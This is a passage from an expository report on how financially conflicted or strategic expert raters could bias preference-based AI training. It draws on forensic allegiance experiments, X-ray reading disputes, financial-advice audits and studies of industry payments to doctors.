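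Other results, including the rubric comparison by Gunjal's team, also show that models are sensitive to labels. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which flipped or noisy preference labels noticeably harmed training, and others that put the share of such labels above 20% in many datasets. None of these experiments used labels from raters with a known financial tie. A lab could run one that does fairly cheaply by training two copies of a model, one with and one without the ratings of doctors whom a company pays, and then asking both about the company's products.

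### Raters who report strategically

The raters in the examples so far report what they believe, even if money has influenced their beliefs. Others might misreport their views to steer the model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters have a reason to do this once they understand how a lab combines their choices. It cites earlier work in which pooled preference training behaves like a Borda count, a voting system that gives an option a point for every rival ranked below it. Voters can help their favourite under this system by ranking its strongest rival last. Similarly, a cardiologist who wanted the model to favour drug X could reject good answers that recommend its main competitor, even when the alternative is a poor answer about something else.

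Economists call a method strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that two existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof. One of their examples has two raters and two answers that differ in two features, labelled here "promotes drug X" and "explains the price". Rater 1 cares only about promoting the drug, and rater 2 only about explaining the price. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of promotion and no explanation of the price.

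A is worth ½ to each rater, for a total of 1, and B is worth ¾ to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2. If both raters are honest, the lab trains the model to give A. Now rater 1 pretends to dislike price explanations as much as he likes promotion. A's apparent total falls to ½ while B's stays at ¾, so the lab trains the model to give B. Rater 1 gains ¼ and rater 2 loses ½. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the model almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

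Complete protection against manipulation can eliminate most of the value a training method could achieve. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case, or 5% with 20 raters. The proof relies on a classic theorem that a voting rule no one can manipulate must either always select one particular voter's choice or always choose between the same two options.

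They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median weight on each feature, so that one rater's exaggeration has little effect. It then picks the model that does best under a cautious estimate based on those medians. The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the model can vary each feature independently. Ignoring constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers, a rater can gain at most about √(d/n) by lying, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. With k raters, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n).

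For the last term in these bounds to be small, n must be much larger than k² × d. With 100 raters and 10 features, each rater would have to make far more than 100,000 comparisons. At one minute per comparison and $150 an hour, even 100,000 would cost $250,000 per rater. The method may do better in practice than in the worst case, but no lab could afford enough comparisons from expert raters to get the guarantee.

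Later researchers, working under different assumptions, found ways to protect against dishonest ratings with smaller losses. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a lab can safely let raters vote on each question separately, because a rater gains nothing by voting for the answer they like less. Raters also gain nothing by lying if the lab picks one of them at random for each question and follows that person's choice. They can gain by lying in ordinary pooled training if their choices vary from one occasion to the next. For example, a rater who mildly prefers brand-name answers, and would honestly choose them 60% of the time, gains influence by choosing them every time. Following a random rater can cause an unlimited loss when a small group cares intensely about something and the majority mildly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited in all four sets of real preferences the researchers examined,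 including one from 2,387 people rating chatbot answers.

A lab can also encourage honesty by giving more weight to raters who have been accurate in the past (a later section discusses reweighting as a remedy). *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) proposes a scheme in which raters state the probability that one answer is the right one and lose weight in proportion to the square of their error. A rater who believes the chance is 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying so and 0.28 for claiming 80%, so exaggerating increases the expected penalty. Hao and Duan prove that the scheme's average loss compared with relying on the single best rater shrinks toward zero over time. They also prove that two simpler schemes have flaws. Raters can game a system that rewards agreement with the majority by copying the majority, and taking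 the median can leave a lasting error even when everyone is honest.

However, this scheme works only if the correct answer eventually becomes known. Hao and Duan have in mind questions about traffic, which road sensors can answer within days. No comparable measurement will establish whether a particular 68-year-old should have switched from warfarin. The scheme also assumes that raters want influence or pay from the platform. A rater whose outside income depends on drug X might accept a lower weight in order to bias a few important answers.

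Strategyproof methods also do not correct sincere bias, which is probably more common among professionals. They remove the reward for lying, but a cardiologist who believes drug X is better can favor it without lying. If most raters share an interest, the median and the majority vote will both reflect it. Kleine Buening and colleagues define the best model as the one the raters value most, assuming that these raters represent the people the model is meant to serve. That assumption fails when lawyers judge whether an answer written for tenants should end with "consult a lawyer".

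## Experiments and audits of experts with a stake

In the brand-name example, a manufacturer's money raises a rater's preference for its drug from 45% to 80%. Those figures are assumed, and no one has measured the real effect for AI answers. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which experts with different interests judged the same material, such as a prisoner's file or a chest X-ray. The experts' judgments differed a great deal in some of these studies, but it is harder to tell how much of the difference the money caused.

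### One set of files, two employers

Twenty US states had laws in 2013 that let courts confine sex offenders in mental hospitals after their prison sentences if they seemed likely to offend again. In these cases both sides hire psychologists or psychiatrists to assess the risk, and the two experts often disagree, each favoring the side that hired them. This could be because the lawyers chose experts who already agreed with them.

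Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ruled out that explanation in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by assigning experts to sides at random. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two common tests if they would return later to score case files for pay. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up, and 108 returned three weeks after the training for what they thought was an ordinary consulting job at $100 a file. A retired lawyer met them for 15 minutes and told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. He also made mildly partisan remarks and hinted at more paid work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The experts then scored the same real files, and only four guessed that the job was fictitious.

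The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), scored from 0 to 40, leaves more room for judgment than the Static-99R, which goes up to 12. PCL-R raters must judge, for example, whether the offender is glib or superficially charming, while the Static-99R relies mostly on facts such as age and criminal record. In all three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher, on average, than those who thought they were working for the defense. A fourth offender had so few psychopathic traits that scores had little room to fall. The Static-99R scores differed less, and the difference between the sides was statistically significant in only one of the four cases, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a blog post that draws on interviews with the researchers. Palo Alto University's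 *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training* likewise attributes the larger effect on the PCL-R to its reliance on clinical inference.

Murrie's team reported effects of up to d = 0.85. Cohen's d expresses the gap between two groups in units of the ordinary spread of scores within them:

d = (average score for the prosecution − average score for the defence) / standard deviation

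If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that the average prosecution expert scores an offender higher than 80% of the defence experts do. If one expert is chosen at random from each side, the prosecution's expert will give the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. That is a large effect by the standards of psychology, but the two sides' scores still overlap a lot. In one case the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's from about 17 to 34.

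The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher on the PCL-R. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. Comparing the two figures probably overstates the effect of taking a side, because the 3% reflects the test's expected measurement error, and these experts disagreed much more than that even with colleagues on their own side. A rough calculation, assuming bell curves and an average gap of three points between the sides, suggests that about 13% of pairs would have shown such a gap without any allegiance. On this estimate, taking a side roughly doubled the number of these gaps. They can matter because a score of 30 or more is usually treated as a sign of danger.

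We can't tell how many of the experts showed the effect, because each worked for only one side and no one knows what scores they would have given for the other. The 29% is a share of pairs, not of people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that some experts showed no bias. The researchers found no traits that identified the others. Experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders did not predict who leaned toward the client, and a handful of extreme scorers did not account for the result.

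The experts were no better at identifying them. When Murrie's team asked who was most vulnerable to this kind of bias, people in the public sector named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones. Murrie told PBS's *Can juries rely on forensic experts* that almost none of them thought they had the problem themselves. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic experts in surveys recommend willpower and introspection as remedies. But a cardiologist who believes her speaking fees don't affect her will see no reason to decline questions about drug X, even if her recruiter lets her decline them.

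### Weaker results in later experiments

Murrie's experiment would be hard to repeat exactly because forensic psychologists now know about the trick. "We're pretty sure they'll never believe us again," Boccaccini said. Later researchers have mostly used simulated cases, with mixed results.

McAuliff and Arter asked 100 specialists in children's testimony to review a police interview with a five-year-old in an invented abuse case, as Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes. They varied which side had hired the expert and how leading the officer's questions were. When the questions were very leading, both sides' experts planned to stress the same weaknesses in court. When the questions were less leading, the prosecution's experts planned to emphasise the interview's strengths more than the defence's experts did. But the side that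 hired them had no significant effect on how accurate they thought the child was or how good they thought the interview was.

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) found a similar split in Germany. In the study, 159 psychologists and psychology students received an ambiguous abuse case and a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. They rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100 and listed the evidence they had found most compelling. Those working for the victim's lawyer gave an average rating of about 27, against 20 for those working for the defence, but the differences among the three groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060). The evidence they listed did differ significantly, but the two sides were only 0.19 apart on a scale from −1 (only evidence against the allegation) to +1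 (only evidence supporting it).

Allegiance may still affect ratings despite these results. Otzipka and Volbert had planned for 206 participants and could not find enough people with the right training, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. More than half of the participants were students, and they received vouchers worth €5 or €7 for judging a case they knew to be fictional. Murrie's experts had practised for years, earned up to $400, believed that a real person's freedom was at stake and had some reason to hope for more work.

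Even so, experimenters have not produced the effect consistently. According to Otzipka and Volbert, Sauerland and colleagues induced allegiance with letters from the two sides, but Arbiyah and colleagues used the same letters and did not. Two Canadian studies found PCL-R gaps like Murrie's in real cases, but the lawyers in those cases may have chosen experts who already leaned their way. The evidence that allegiance strongly affects experts' scores therefore depends a good deal on one well-designed experiment.

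These experiments also tested ways to reduce the effect, with little success. Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants had to fill in a table comparing each piece of evidence with three explanations, including a deliberate lie and a memory that someone else had suggested. The table made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they stressed. Sauerland's team had no success with two simpler methods: asking people to consider both sides and giving them alternative scenarios.

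### How lawyers find a willing expert

In a talk summarised as *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014), Murrie and Boccaccini distinguish two reasons why an expert's opinion might match a client's interest. The client may have chosen an expert who already held that opinion (selection), or an honest expert may have drifted toward the client's side after being hired (the allegiance effect). Murrie's experiment isolated the allegiance effect. In real disputes, lawyers can choose their experts, and the gaps between experts are often much larger.

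The most striking example comes from asbestos lawsuits. People who claim that asbestos damaged their lungs need a chest X-ray to support the claim, read by a "B reader", a doctor who has passed a US government exam in spotting dust disease. Gitlin and colleagues (2004) collected X-rays that plaintiffs' lawyers had used in litigation and asked six other B readers, with no part in the lawsuits, to read them again. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported the results for 492 films in *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony* and in a follow-up, *The back story on asbestos x-ray B readers*:

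| Reading | Lawyers' readers | Independent readers |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal lung tissue | 95.9% | 4.5% |
| Abnormal lung lining consistent with dust disease | 26.4% | 7.6% |
| Film of good quality | 66.5% | 33.4% |
| Film unreadable | 0% | 5% |

Honest disagreement between two randomly chosen doctors could not plausibly explain a gap of 91 percentage points. An editorial published with the study noted that earlier research had found variation of about 30% in how doctors read chest X-rays, and raised the question of whether some X-ray readers had abandoned the truth for money.

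But the 95.9% is a misleading measure of the readers, because the lawyers had used these films based on their readers' positive findings. Films that the same readers had called normal would not have supported a lawsuit, so they were not in the sample. As an extreme example, suppose that none of the workers were ill and that every reader, on either side, mistakenly called 4.5% of films abnormal at random. If the lawyers kept only the films their own readers had called abnormal, those readers would have called 100% of the sample abnormal, and independent readers would call 4.5% of it abnormal. These figures would look much like Gitlin's even though no reader was biased.

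The example is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the lawyers would need about 22 readings for each film they could use, and real errors are not random. A faint shadow that misleads one doctor may well mislead the next. But one plaintiffs' lawyer said that his firm's readers found asbestos damage in only about 15% of cases, which would mean that most readings never reached a court. Lawyers can also choose among doctors. Leonard Berlin, who co-wrote the editorial, told AuntMinnie that a "friendly" reader who tends to see disease soon becomes well known and gets called very often. Such a reader need not be dishonest, because a doctor who over-reads X-rays out of ignorance will get the same calls.

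The study had its own conflict of interest, because a lawyer who defended companies against asbestos claims had helped start it, along with one of its authors. Afzal Ahmed, a B reader in West Virginia, objected that the six independent readers had differed widely on matters such as film quality and had not reread any of their films as a check. Attfield and Petsonk (2004), in *Proficiency, Procedures, and "B" Readers' Classifications of Radiographs for Pneumoconiosis*, noted that letters to the journal had criticised the study's design and conclusions. They also pointed out that no gold standard exists for reading these films, and that experienced readers differ consistently even after intensive training. The independent readers' 4.5% may therefore be too low, although it would have to be too low by a very large factor for the original readings to be right.

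A larger study of coal miners comes closer to separating selection from drift. In *Association between Financial Conflicts of Interest and International Labor Office Classifications* (2021), Friedman, De and colleagues analysed 63,780 X-ray readings by 264 doctors in claims for black lung disease. Doctors who had worked mostly for mining companies in court cases found no disease in 92.6% of their readings, compared with 24.8% for doctors who had worked mostly for miners. Fifty-two doctors found no disease in at least 99% of the X-rays they read.

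In this system the Department of Labor pays for the first reading of each miner's X-ray, and the miner or the company can then ask for others. Many doctors have done both first and later readings, so Friedman's team could compare their readings under different payers. The table gives the share of readings that found no disease.

| Doctors | Department paid | Someone else paid |
|---|---|---|
| Worked only for the Department | 63.2% | – |
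| Had ever worked for a mining company | 77.2% | 90.2% |
| Had ever worked for a miner | 52.3% | 48.4% |

Doctors who had worked for mining companies found no disease 14 points more often than doctors who worked only for the Department, even when the Department paid. Selection would explain this, since companies have reason to hire sceptical doctors. The figure rose by another 13 points when someone else paid, which is consistent with drift. The change was only about four points for doctors who had worked for miners, so selection may account for most of their lean.

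The split is only approximate because the doctors were not reading the same X-rays under each payer, and some did far more readings than others. Companies' lawyers may also have withheld readings that hurt their case, which would raise the 90.2% without any doctor changing an opinion. Concern about such withholding led the Department to require, starting in 2017, the disclosure of all medical evidence.

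If raters drift toward whoever pays them, a lab can hide the payer's identity or change who pays, as in a field experiment on auditors. Neither measure would help if the bias comes from selection, because the raters already held their opinions when they were hired. The lab would then have to change how it recruits and check that it isn't filtering the ratings itself, for example by dropping raters whose judgments displease a project manager.

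### Advisers who take their own advice

A third possibility is that experts sincerely believe in what they are paid to recommend. This may be true of some of the sceptical black lung doctors, in which case they would find no disease whoever paid them. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, quotes a physician, Dr. DePonte, who knows of several colleagues who don't believe the disease exists.

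The best evidence on sincere belief comes from finance. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar trained people to pose as clients with different investments and sent them to financial advisers. Some said they had been chasing recent high returns, a habit that leads to more trading and suits an adviser's financial interests. Others presented portfolios of low-fee index funds, which track the market and earn an adviser little. The advisers encouraged the return-chasers. They also pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even on clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

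This method has an advantage over asking advisers about their motives, because the advisers thought they were talking to real clients. The researchers also controlled each client's portfolio, so they could see how the advice changed with it. But every adviser had the same kind of incentive. Without a comparison group of advisers who earned nothing from expensive funds, the audit shows that the advice followed the advisers' interests but not that those interests caused it.

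*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examined how Canadian advisers invested their own money. The advisers typically invested much as their clients did, trading often, chasing returns and buying expensive actively managed funds. This suggests that they weren't knowingly selling bad products, since they would then have been expected to buy better ones for themselves. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, so they probably weren't doing it just to make their sales pitch more convincing.

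The two studies are compatible, because an adviser can believe in advice that costs the client money and benefits the adviser. The incentive may still have influenced which beliefs advisers hold. People who like active funds may be more likely to take up selling them, and years of sales training could persuade those who had doubts. Neither study measured how the beliefs formed.

Sincere belief is the harder problem for a lab. Suppose a lab wants ratings of answers about retirement savings and excludes everyone who currently earns commissions. It might hire advisers who used to earn them. If they are like the Canadian advisers, they will still reward answers that recommend expensive funds. They could truthfully report that they have no conflict of interest, and paying them more or hiding the product's name would not change their view of index funds. The lab would do better to give raters good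 evidence on fees and returns before they start, or to have people with different views write the rubric together. If the evidence is unsettled, the chatbot's answer should probably mention the disagreement.

The same reasoning applies to the cardiologist. She may favour drug X because its maker pays her, or the maker may pay her because she already favoured it. She may also be right about the drug. Her ratings would look the same in all three cases.

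### Courtrooms and rating tasks

Rating an AI answer is like scoring a case file: an expert reads a document, applies a list of criteria and gives a number, usually for pay and often in the hope of more work. A criterion such as "explains the risks in a balanced way" leaves as much to the grader's judgment as the PCL-R's item on superficial charm, while "states that the drug can cause bleeding" leaves very little. Murrie's results with the PCL-R and the Static-99R suggest that graders with a stake would differ more on the first kind of criterion.

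Specific criteria would not remove the problem, however. *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, from Palo Alto University, describes a survey of 109 evaluators by Chevalier and colleagues. Those who usually worked for the prosecution tended to report Static-99R results in ways that suggested the highest risk. Evaluators can do this without changing the score, for instance by comparing an offender with a high-risk group or quoting reoffending rates over ten years. Experts writing a rubric make similar choices when they decide which criteria to include and how much weight to give each one. McAuliff and Arter's experts and Otzipka and Volbert's participants also favoured their clients more clearly in the evidence they emphasised than in their overall ratings. Because writing a rubric mostly means deciding what to emphasise, it may be more exposed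 to allegiance than grading is, and a lab that audited only its experts' grades could miss the effect.

In a trial, the other side can hire its own expert and cross-examine the first one, a protection that rating projects usually lack. It doesn't always work well. In disputed black lung claims, for example, companies' doctors supplied two to four times as many readings as miners' doctors. But the opposing side at least has a reason to look for errors. When a cardiologist adds "names drug X as the first choice" to a rubric, no one on the project is assigned to argue for a competing drug. Other raters may disagree with her, but they may also share her ties or never see the rubric.

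Most raters have no client who wants a particular answer. Murrie's experts knew which result would please the lawyer who had hinted at more work. A doctor rating answers about blood thinners usually doesn't know which drug the lab would prefer, and the lab probably has no preference. The company that pays her speaking fees does, but it didn't commission the ratings and will normally never see them. Its influence on her should therefore be weaker than the lawyer's influence in court, but it may last longer, since a doctor can work with a drug company for years and Murrie's experts spent 15 minutes with their lawyer.

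Murrie's result can at least replace the invented figure in the brand-name example. If raters' opinions of each answer vary as the forensic scores did, and a tie to the manufacturer raises their opinion of the brand-name answer by 0.85 standard deviations, raters with ties would choose that answer 68% of the time, compared with 45% for other raters and the 80% assumed in the example. If raters with ties made 20% of the comparisons, with β again at 0.1, the chatbot would recommend the brand-name drug 47% of the time after training, compared with 69% in the original example and 12% without those raters. Half that effect may be more realistic, because 0.85 was the largest Murrie's team found and raters are probably swayed less than the forensic experts were. The chatbot would then recommend the brand-name drug 26% of the time.

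## Company payments, prescribing and clinical guidelines

Researchers can use Open Payments to compare what companies give doctors with what those doctors prescribe to real patients. But companies don't assign payments at random, so it is hard to tell whether the money changed what doctors prescribed or went to doctors who would have prescribed the same drugs anyway.

### Who receives the money

The newest release of Open Payments, a database run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), is from June 2026 and covers payments made in 2025. Companies reported a total of $14.67 billion, according to CMS's *Data Overview*. This consisted of $9.50 billion in research funding, $1.25 billion in stakes in the companies held by doctors and their close relatives, and $3.92 billion in "general payments", such as speaking and consulting fees, travel and meals. The records name 667,898 physicians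 and 1,833 companies. In 2018 the total was $11.07 billion, according to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026).

Most American doctors receive money from companies, but usually very little. Sayed, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Industry Payments to US Physicians by Specialty and Product Type*, added up non-research payments from August 2013 to the end of 2022. About 57% of the 1.4 million eligible doctors received at least one. The median doctor received $48 over the whole period. The top 0.1%, about 1,450 doctors, averaged nearly $2 million each and received almost a quarter of the total.

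Cardiologists receive more company money than most physicians. Nearly 72% of them received a payment in those years, and the median was $1,764. *Industry Payments to Cardiologists Are Associated With Higher Medicare Spending* (Ellenbogen et al., 2026) found that 82% of the 26,805 cardiologists it studied received a payment in 2022. The two drugs that accounted for the most money in Sayed's data were Xarelto ($176 million) and Eliquis ($103 million), both newer blood thinners that compete with warfarin. A lab that hired cardiologists to rate answers to the warfarin question would therefore be relying on one of the specialties that companies pay most to judge the two drugs linked to the largest payments.

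Makers of AI devices have begun to pay doctors too. Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025), in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, traced $59.3 million in non-research payments to 46,315 clinicians between 2017 and 2023. The annual amount rose from $5.3 million to $14.5 million but was still only about 1% of all device payments. Three quarters of the heart rhythm specialists who treat Medicare patients received some of these payments, and one company, Biosense Webster, supplied 82.5% of the money in that field. No approved device used a large language model when the paper came out, so the payments were not for work on chatbots, but they could create a conflict for a doctor who rates a chatbot's answer about, say, software that reads heart scans. Shah told Penn LDI, a health policy institute, that no one yet knows whether the payments affect how doctors use the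 devices.

A payment made in January 2026 will probably not appear in the database until June 2027, and companies can ask CMS to delay publishing some research payments for up to four years. The cardiologist who ran the trial of drug X might therefore have no visible tie to its maker when her results are new and her opinion is most in demand.

### What paid doctors prescribe

Multiple sclerosis is a useful test because several companies compete to sell drugs for it and patients usually stay on a treatment for years. Ahmed Sayed and colleagues studied 7,401 neurologists who prescribed 20 of these drugs, made by 10 companies, between 2015 and 2019, as BMJ Group reported in August 2025. They matched each neurologist's general payments to prescriptions under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Nearly 79% took money from at least one drug company. The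 median amount was $779, according to HealthDay's *Industry Payments Common Among Neurologists Prescribing MS Drugs* (2025), and the top tenth of recipients received 95% of the total.

Neurologists were 13% more likely to prescribe a company's drugs if that company had paid them. For speaking fees and similar payments, the kind our cardiologist takes, the figure was 53%. The link was also stronger when the payments were larger, more recent or continued for longer:

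| Payments from the company | Increase in likelihood of prescribing its drugs |
|---|---|
| $50 | 10% |
| $500 | 26% |
| $5,000 | 50% |
| One year of payments | 12% |
| Five years in a row | 78% |
| Payment four years earlier | 3% |
| Payment in the same year | 34% |

*Industry Payments and Prescribing Patterns of Pulmonary Hypertension Therapies* (Tarras, Murayama and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,502 doctors who prescribed drugs for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Between 2014 and 2022, Medicare spending on these drugs was also higher where companies had paid doctors more in connection with them. However, the doctors were prescribing appropriate, standard treatments, according to Tarras's comments in *How do financial conflicts of interest influence medical prescribing practices?* (2026). Raters with such ties might never favour a dangerous answer, in which case a lab that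 checked their work only for medical errors would find nothing wrong.

Even an inexpensive meal may affect what a doctor prescribes. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026) describes a study of doctors who had accepted meals worth $20 or less from companies promoting a leading brand. In all four drug classes studied, these doctors were more likely than other doctors to prescribe the promoted brand over its alternatives. A lab that asked raters to declare only large payments would miss ties of this size.

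### Whether the money or the preference came first

These patterns could also arise because companies pay doctors who already favour their drug. A company looking for a speaker wants someone who knows and likes the product, and such a doctor probably prescribes it already. In the multiple sclerosis data, neurologists who wrote more prescriptions were more likely to receive payments, which fits this explanation. A company would also have reason to pay its most loyal prescribers more, and for longer, so the rising figures in the table do not establish which explanation is right. Only the effect of recency is harder to explain this way, because a neurologist who has always preferred a drug should keep prescribing it whether the last payment came this year or four years ago. But the company may have stopped paying neurologists who had become less keen on the drug.

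Ellenbogen's team found that each extra $10,000 in payments to a cardiologist was associated with $14.10 more in fees per Medicare patient, compared with an average of $244. The team raised the same doubt about this result, since companies may have preferred cardiologists who were quick to adopt new treatments. But the researchers thought it unlikely that companies would keep paying without some financial return.

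The timing of payments can help show whether they change prescribing or simply go to doctors who already prefer the drug. *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) examined cancer drugs that doctors administer to Medicare patients. In the year after a doctor received a marketing payment, prescribing of the associated drug rose by 4%. The rise began sharply in the month of the payment and faded within a year. A long-standing preference would not produce a jump in that month. Companies could still time payments to reach doctors who were about to start using the drug, but they would have to guess the month correctly again and again.

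The 4% is much smaller than the 13% for multiple sclerosis drugs, as one would expect if targeting explained a good part of the simple association. But the gap is weak evidence, because the two figures measure different things for different diseases.

Researchers can also look for changes in payments that have nothing to do with a doctor's opinion of the drug. In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues used the spillover effects of academic medical centres' conflict-of-interest policies on payments to other doctors. They found that payments affected the prescribing of a class of cardiovascular drugs, and that companies targeted the doctors who responded most. This differs from rewarding existing supporters. If companies target responsive doctors well, paying a doctor chosen at random would have a smaller effect than the payments companies actually make.

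King and colleagues studied medical schools' policies instead. According to NEJM CardioExchange's *The Influence of Medical School Gift Restrictions on Doctors’ Prescription Decisions* (2013), they found that gift restrictions led graduates to prescribe fewer of certain expensive new psychiatric drugs, relative to older, cheaper ones. Companies can't have caused this by choosing friendly doctors, because the schools set the policies. But students who disliked drug marketing may have preferred schools with strict rules, if the rules were widely known.

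The only randomised evidence here is about attitudes, which may be closer to rating answers than prescribing is. In a trial that Lexchin describes, researchers exposed students at two American medical schools to small promotional items for the cholesterol drug Lipitor. At the school without strict limits on drug marketing, the students then had more favourable implicit attitudes toward Lipitor than toward its rival Zocor. At the school with strict limits, the items had the opposite effect. The trial suggests that a trivial gift can change how people feel about a drug, and that training affects the direction of the change. It doesn't show that the students would have prescribed differently or graded an answer about Lipitor more highly.

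None of the payment studies can fully separate the effect of the money from the effect of the information, because a dinner paid for by a company usually comes with a sales talk. A doctor who prescribes more of a drug afterwards may feel grateful to the company, or may have learned something about the drug.

Payments may lead doctors to favor a company's drug, or the company may pay doctors who already favor it. The difference matters to a legislature considering a ban on payments, because a ban can change prescribing only if the payments influence it. It matters less to a lab that wants to know which raters lean toward the drug, because payment records can help identify them in either case.

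### Altruism and payments

The average effect may also conceal large differences among doctors. Huang, Li and Basu, in *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, used data from an experiment in which American primary care doctors and cardiologists divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. Each doctor made 25 decisions. The cost of giving varied, so that a dollar given up might be worth more or less than a dollar to the stranger, and the researchers paid out one of the decisions for real. They then estimated how much weight each doctor gave to the two payouts, using this formula:

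satisfaction = [α × (own payout)^ρ + (1 − α) × (stranger's payout)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A doctor with an α of 1 cares only about their own payout, and one with an α of 0 cares only about the stranger's. The other parameter, ρ, measures whether the doctor prefers equal payouts or the largest total. The researchers called doctors altruistic if their α was below 0.5 by a statistically reliable margin. Of the 267 doctors in the final sample, 48 (18%) met this definition.

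After adjusting for age, sex, specialty and type of practice, the researchers estimated that the other doctors received $1,775 more a year from industry than the altruistic ones, or about twice as much. They then tracked each doctor's prescriptions of a drug before and after the doctor's first payment connected with it. Altruistic doctors' prescriptions of the drug were already rising before that payment. This fits the targeting explanation, although doctors who were coming to favor a drug may also have been more willing to accept an invitation from its maker.

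To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues compared doctors who had just received their first payment for a drug with doctors who would receive one later. This removed the earlier difference in trends. A year after the payment, the non-altruistic doctors were filing about 2.5 more Medicare claims for the drug, while the altruistic doctors were filing about 2.8 fewer. The altruistic doctors may have wanted to avoid appearing influenced by the payment, or may have concluded that the drug wasn't worth its price.

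The increase among non-altruistic doctors is the more reliable of the two results, because it persisted when the researchers allowed for the possibility that paid and unpaid doctors would have followed different trends even without the payments. The decrease among altruistic doctors did not persist under that test, and it is based on only 48 people.

The gap between altruistic and other cardiologists was wide for blood thinners and diabetes drugs, many of which are close substitutes. For other cardiovascular drugs, some of which have few alternatives, the gap was small, and both groups prescribed more after a payment. Payments therefore seem most likely to distort a rater's choice between two similar drugs. Ratings also have the most effect on a model when the options are this close. A lab could not easily avoid the problem by hiring altruistic doctors, since Huang and colleagues found almost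 no link between altruism and the facts on a CV.

### What guideline authors recommend

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for treating a condition, usually written by a panel of experts after a review of the evidence. Writing a guideline resembles writing a rubric more than prescribing does, because guidelines and rubrics both define a good answer in advance. Ties to industry are common among guideline authors. Lexchin cites an analysis of 37 studies covering 14,764 authors, 45% of whom had at least one conflict of interest. The share ranged from 6% to 100% across the studies.

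The fullest review of whether such ties go with different recommendations is Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, which Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues published in 2020. They found 21 studies of guidelines, reports from official advisory committees, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, which are articles that summarise research without a systematic search. The review reports its results as relative risks:

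relative risk = share of favourable documents among those with conflicts / share among those without

A relative risk of 1 means no difference. If 50% of guidelines by authors without ties recommended a drug, a relative risk of 1.26 would mean that 63% of guidelines by authors with ties did. The 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty due to chance. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no difference.

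| Type of document | Documents analysed | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

For every type of document, authors with financial ties made favourable recommendations more often, but each interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. In the example of a drug that 50% of authors without ties recommend, the interval for guidelines corresponds to about 47% to 85% of authors with ties. Only the combined interval excludes 1, and the reviewers had not planned that analysis.

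Combining studies reduces random error but does not remove flaws the studies share. In 15 of the 21 studies, the documents compared could have differed in ways other than financial ties, such as covering different drugs for different patients. Suppose a company with a very effective drug can afford to hire many consultants, while a small company with a weak drug hires none. An honest panel would recommend the first drug and reject the second. Comparing the two guidelines would then make financial ties appear to influence recommendations even if no author was biased. The Cochrane reviewers stress this risk but still conclude that financial ties are associated with favourable recommendations.

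*Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control* (Norris, Holmer et al., 2013) compared how 13 diabetes guidelines treated the same drugs. On average, 44% of a guideline's authors declared a financial tie, and 30% had one to the maker of a patented drug that the guideline recommended. The researchers found no significant relationship between authors' ties and the drugs their guidelines recommended.

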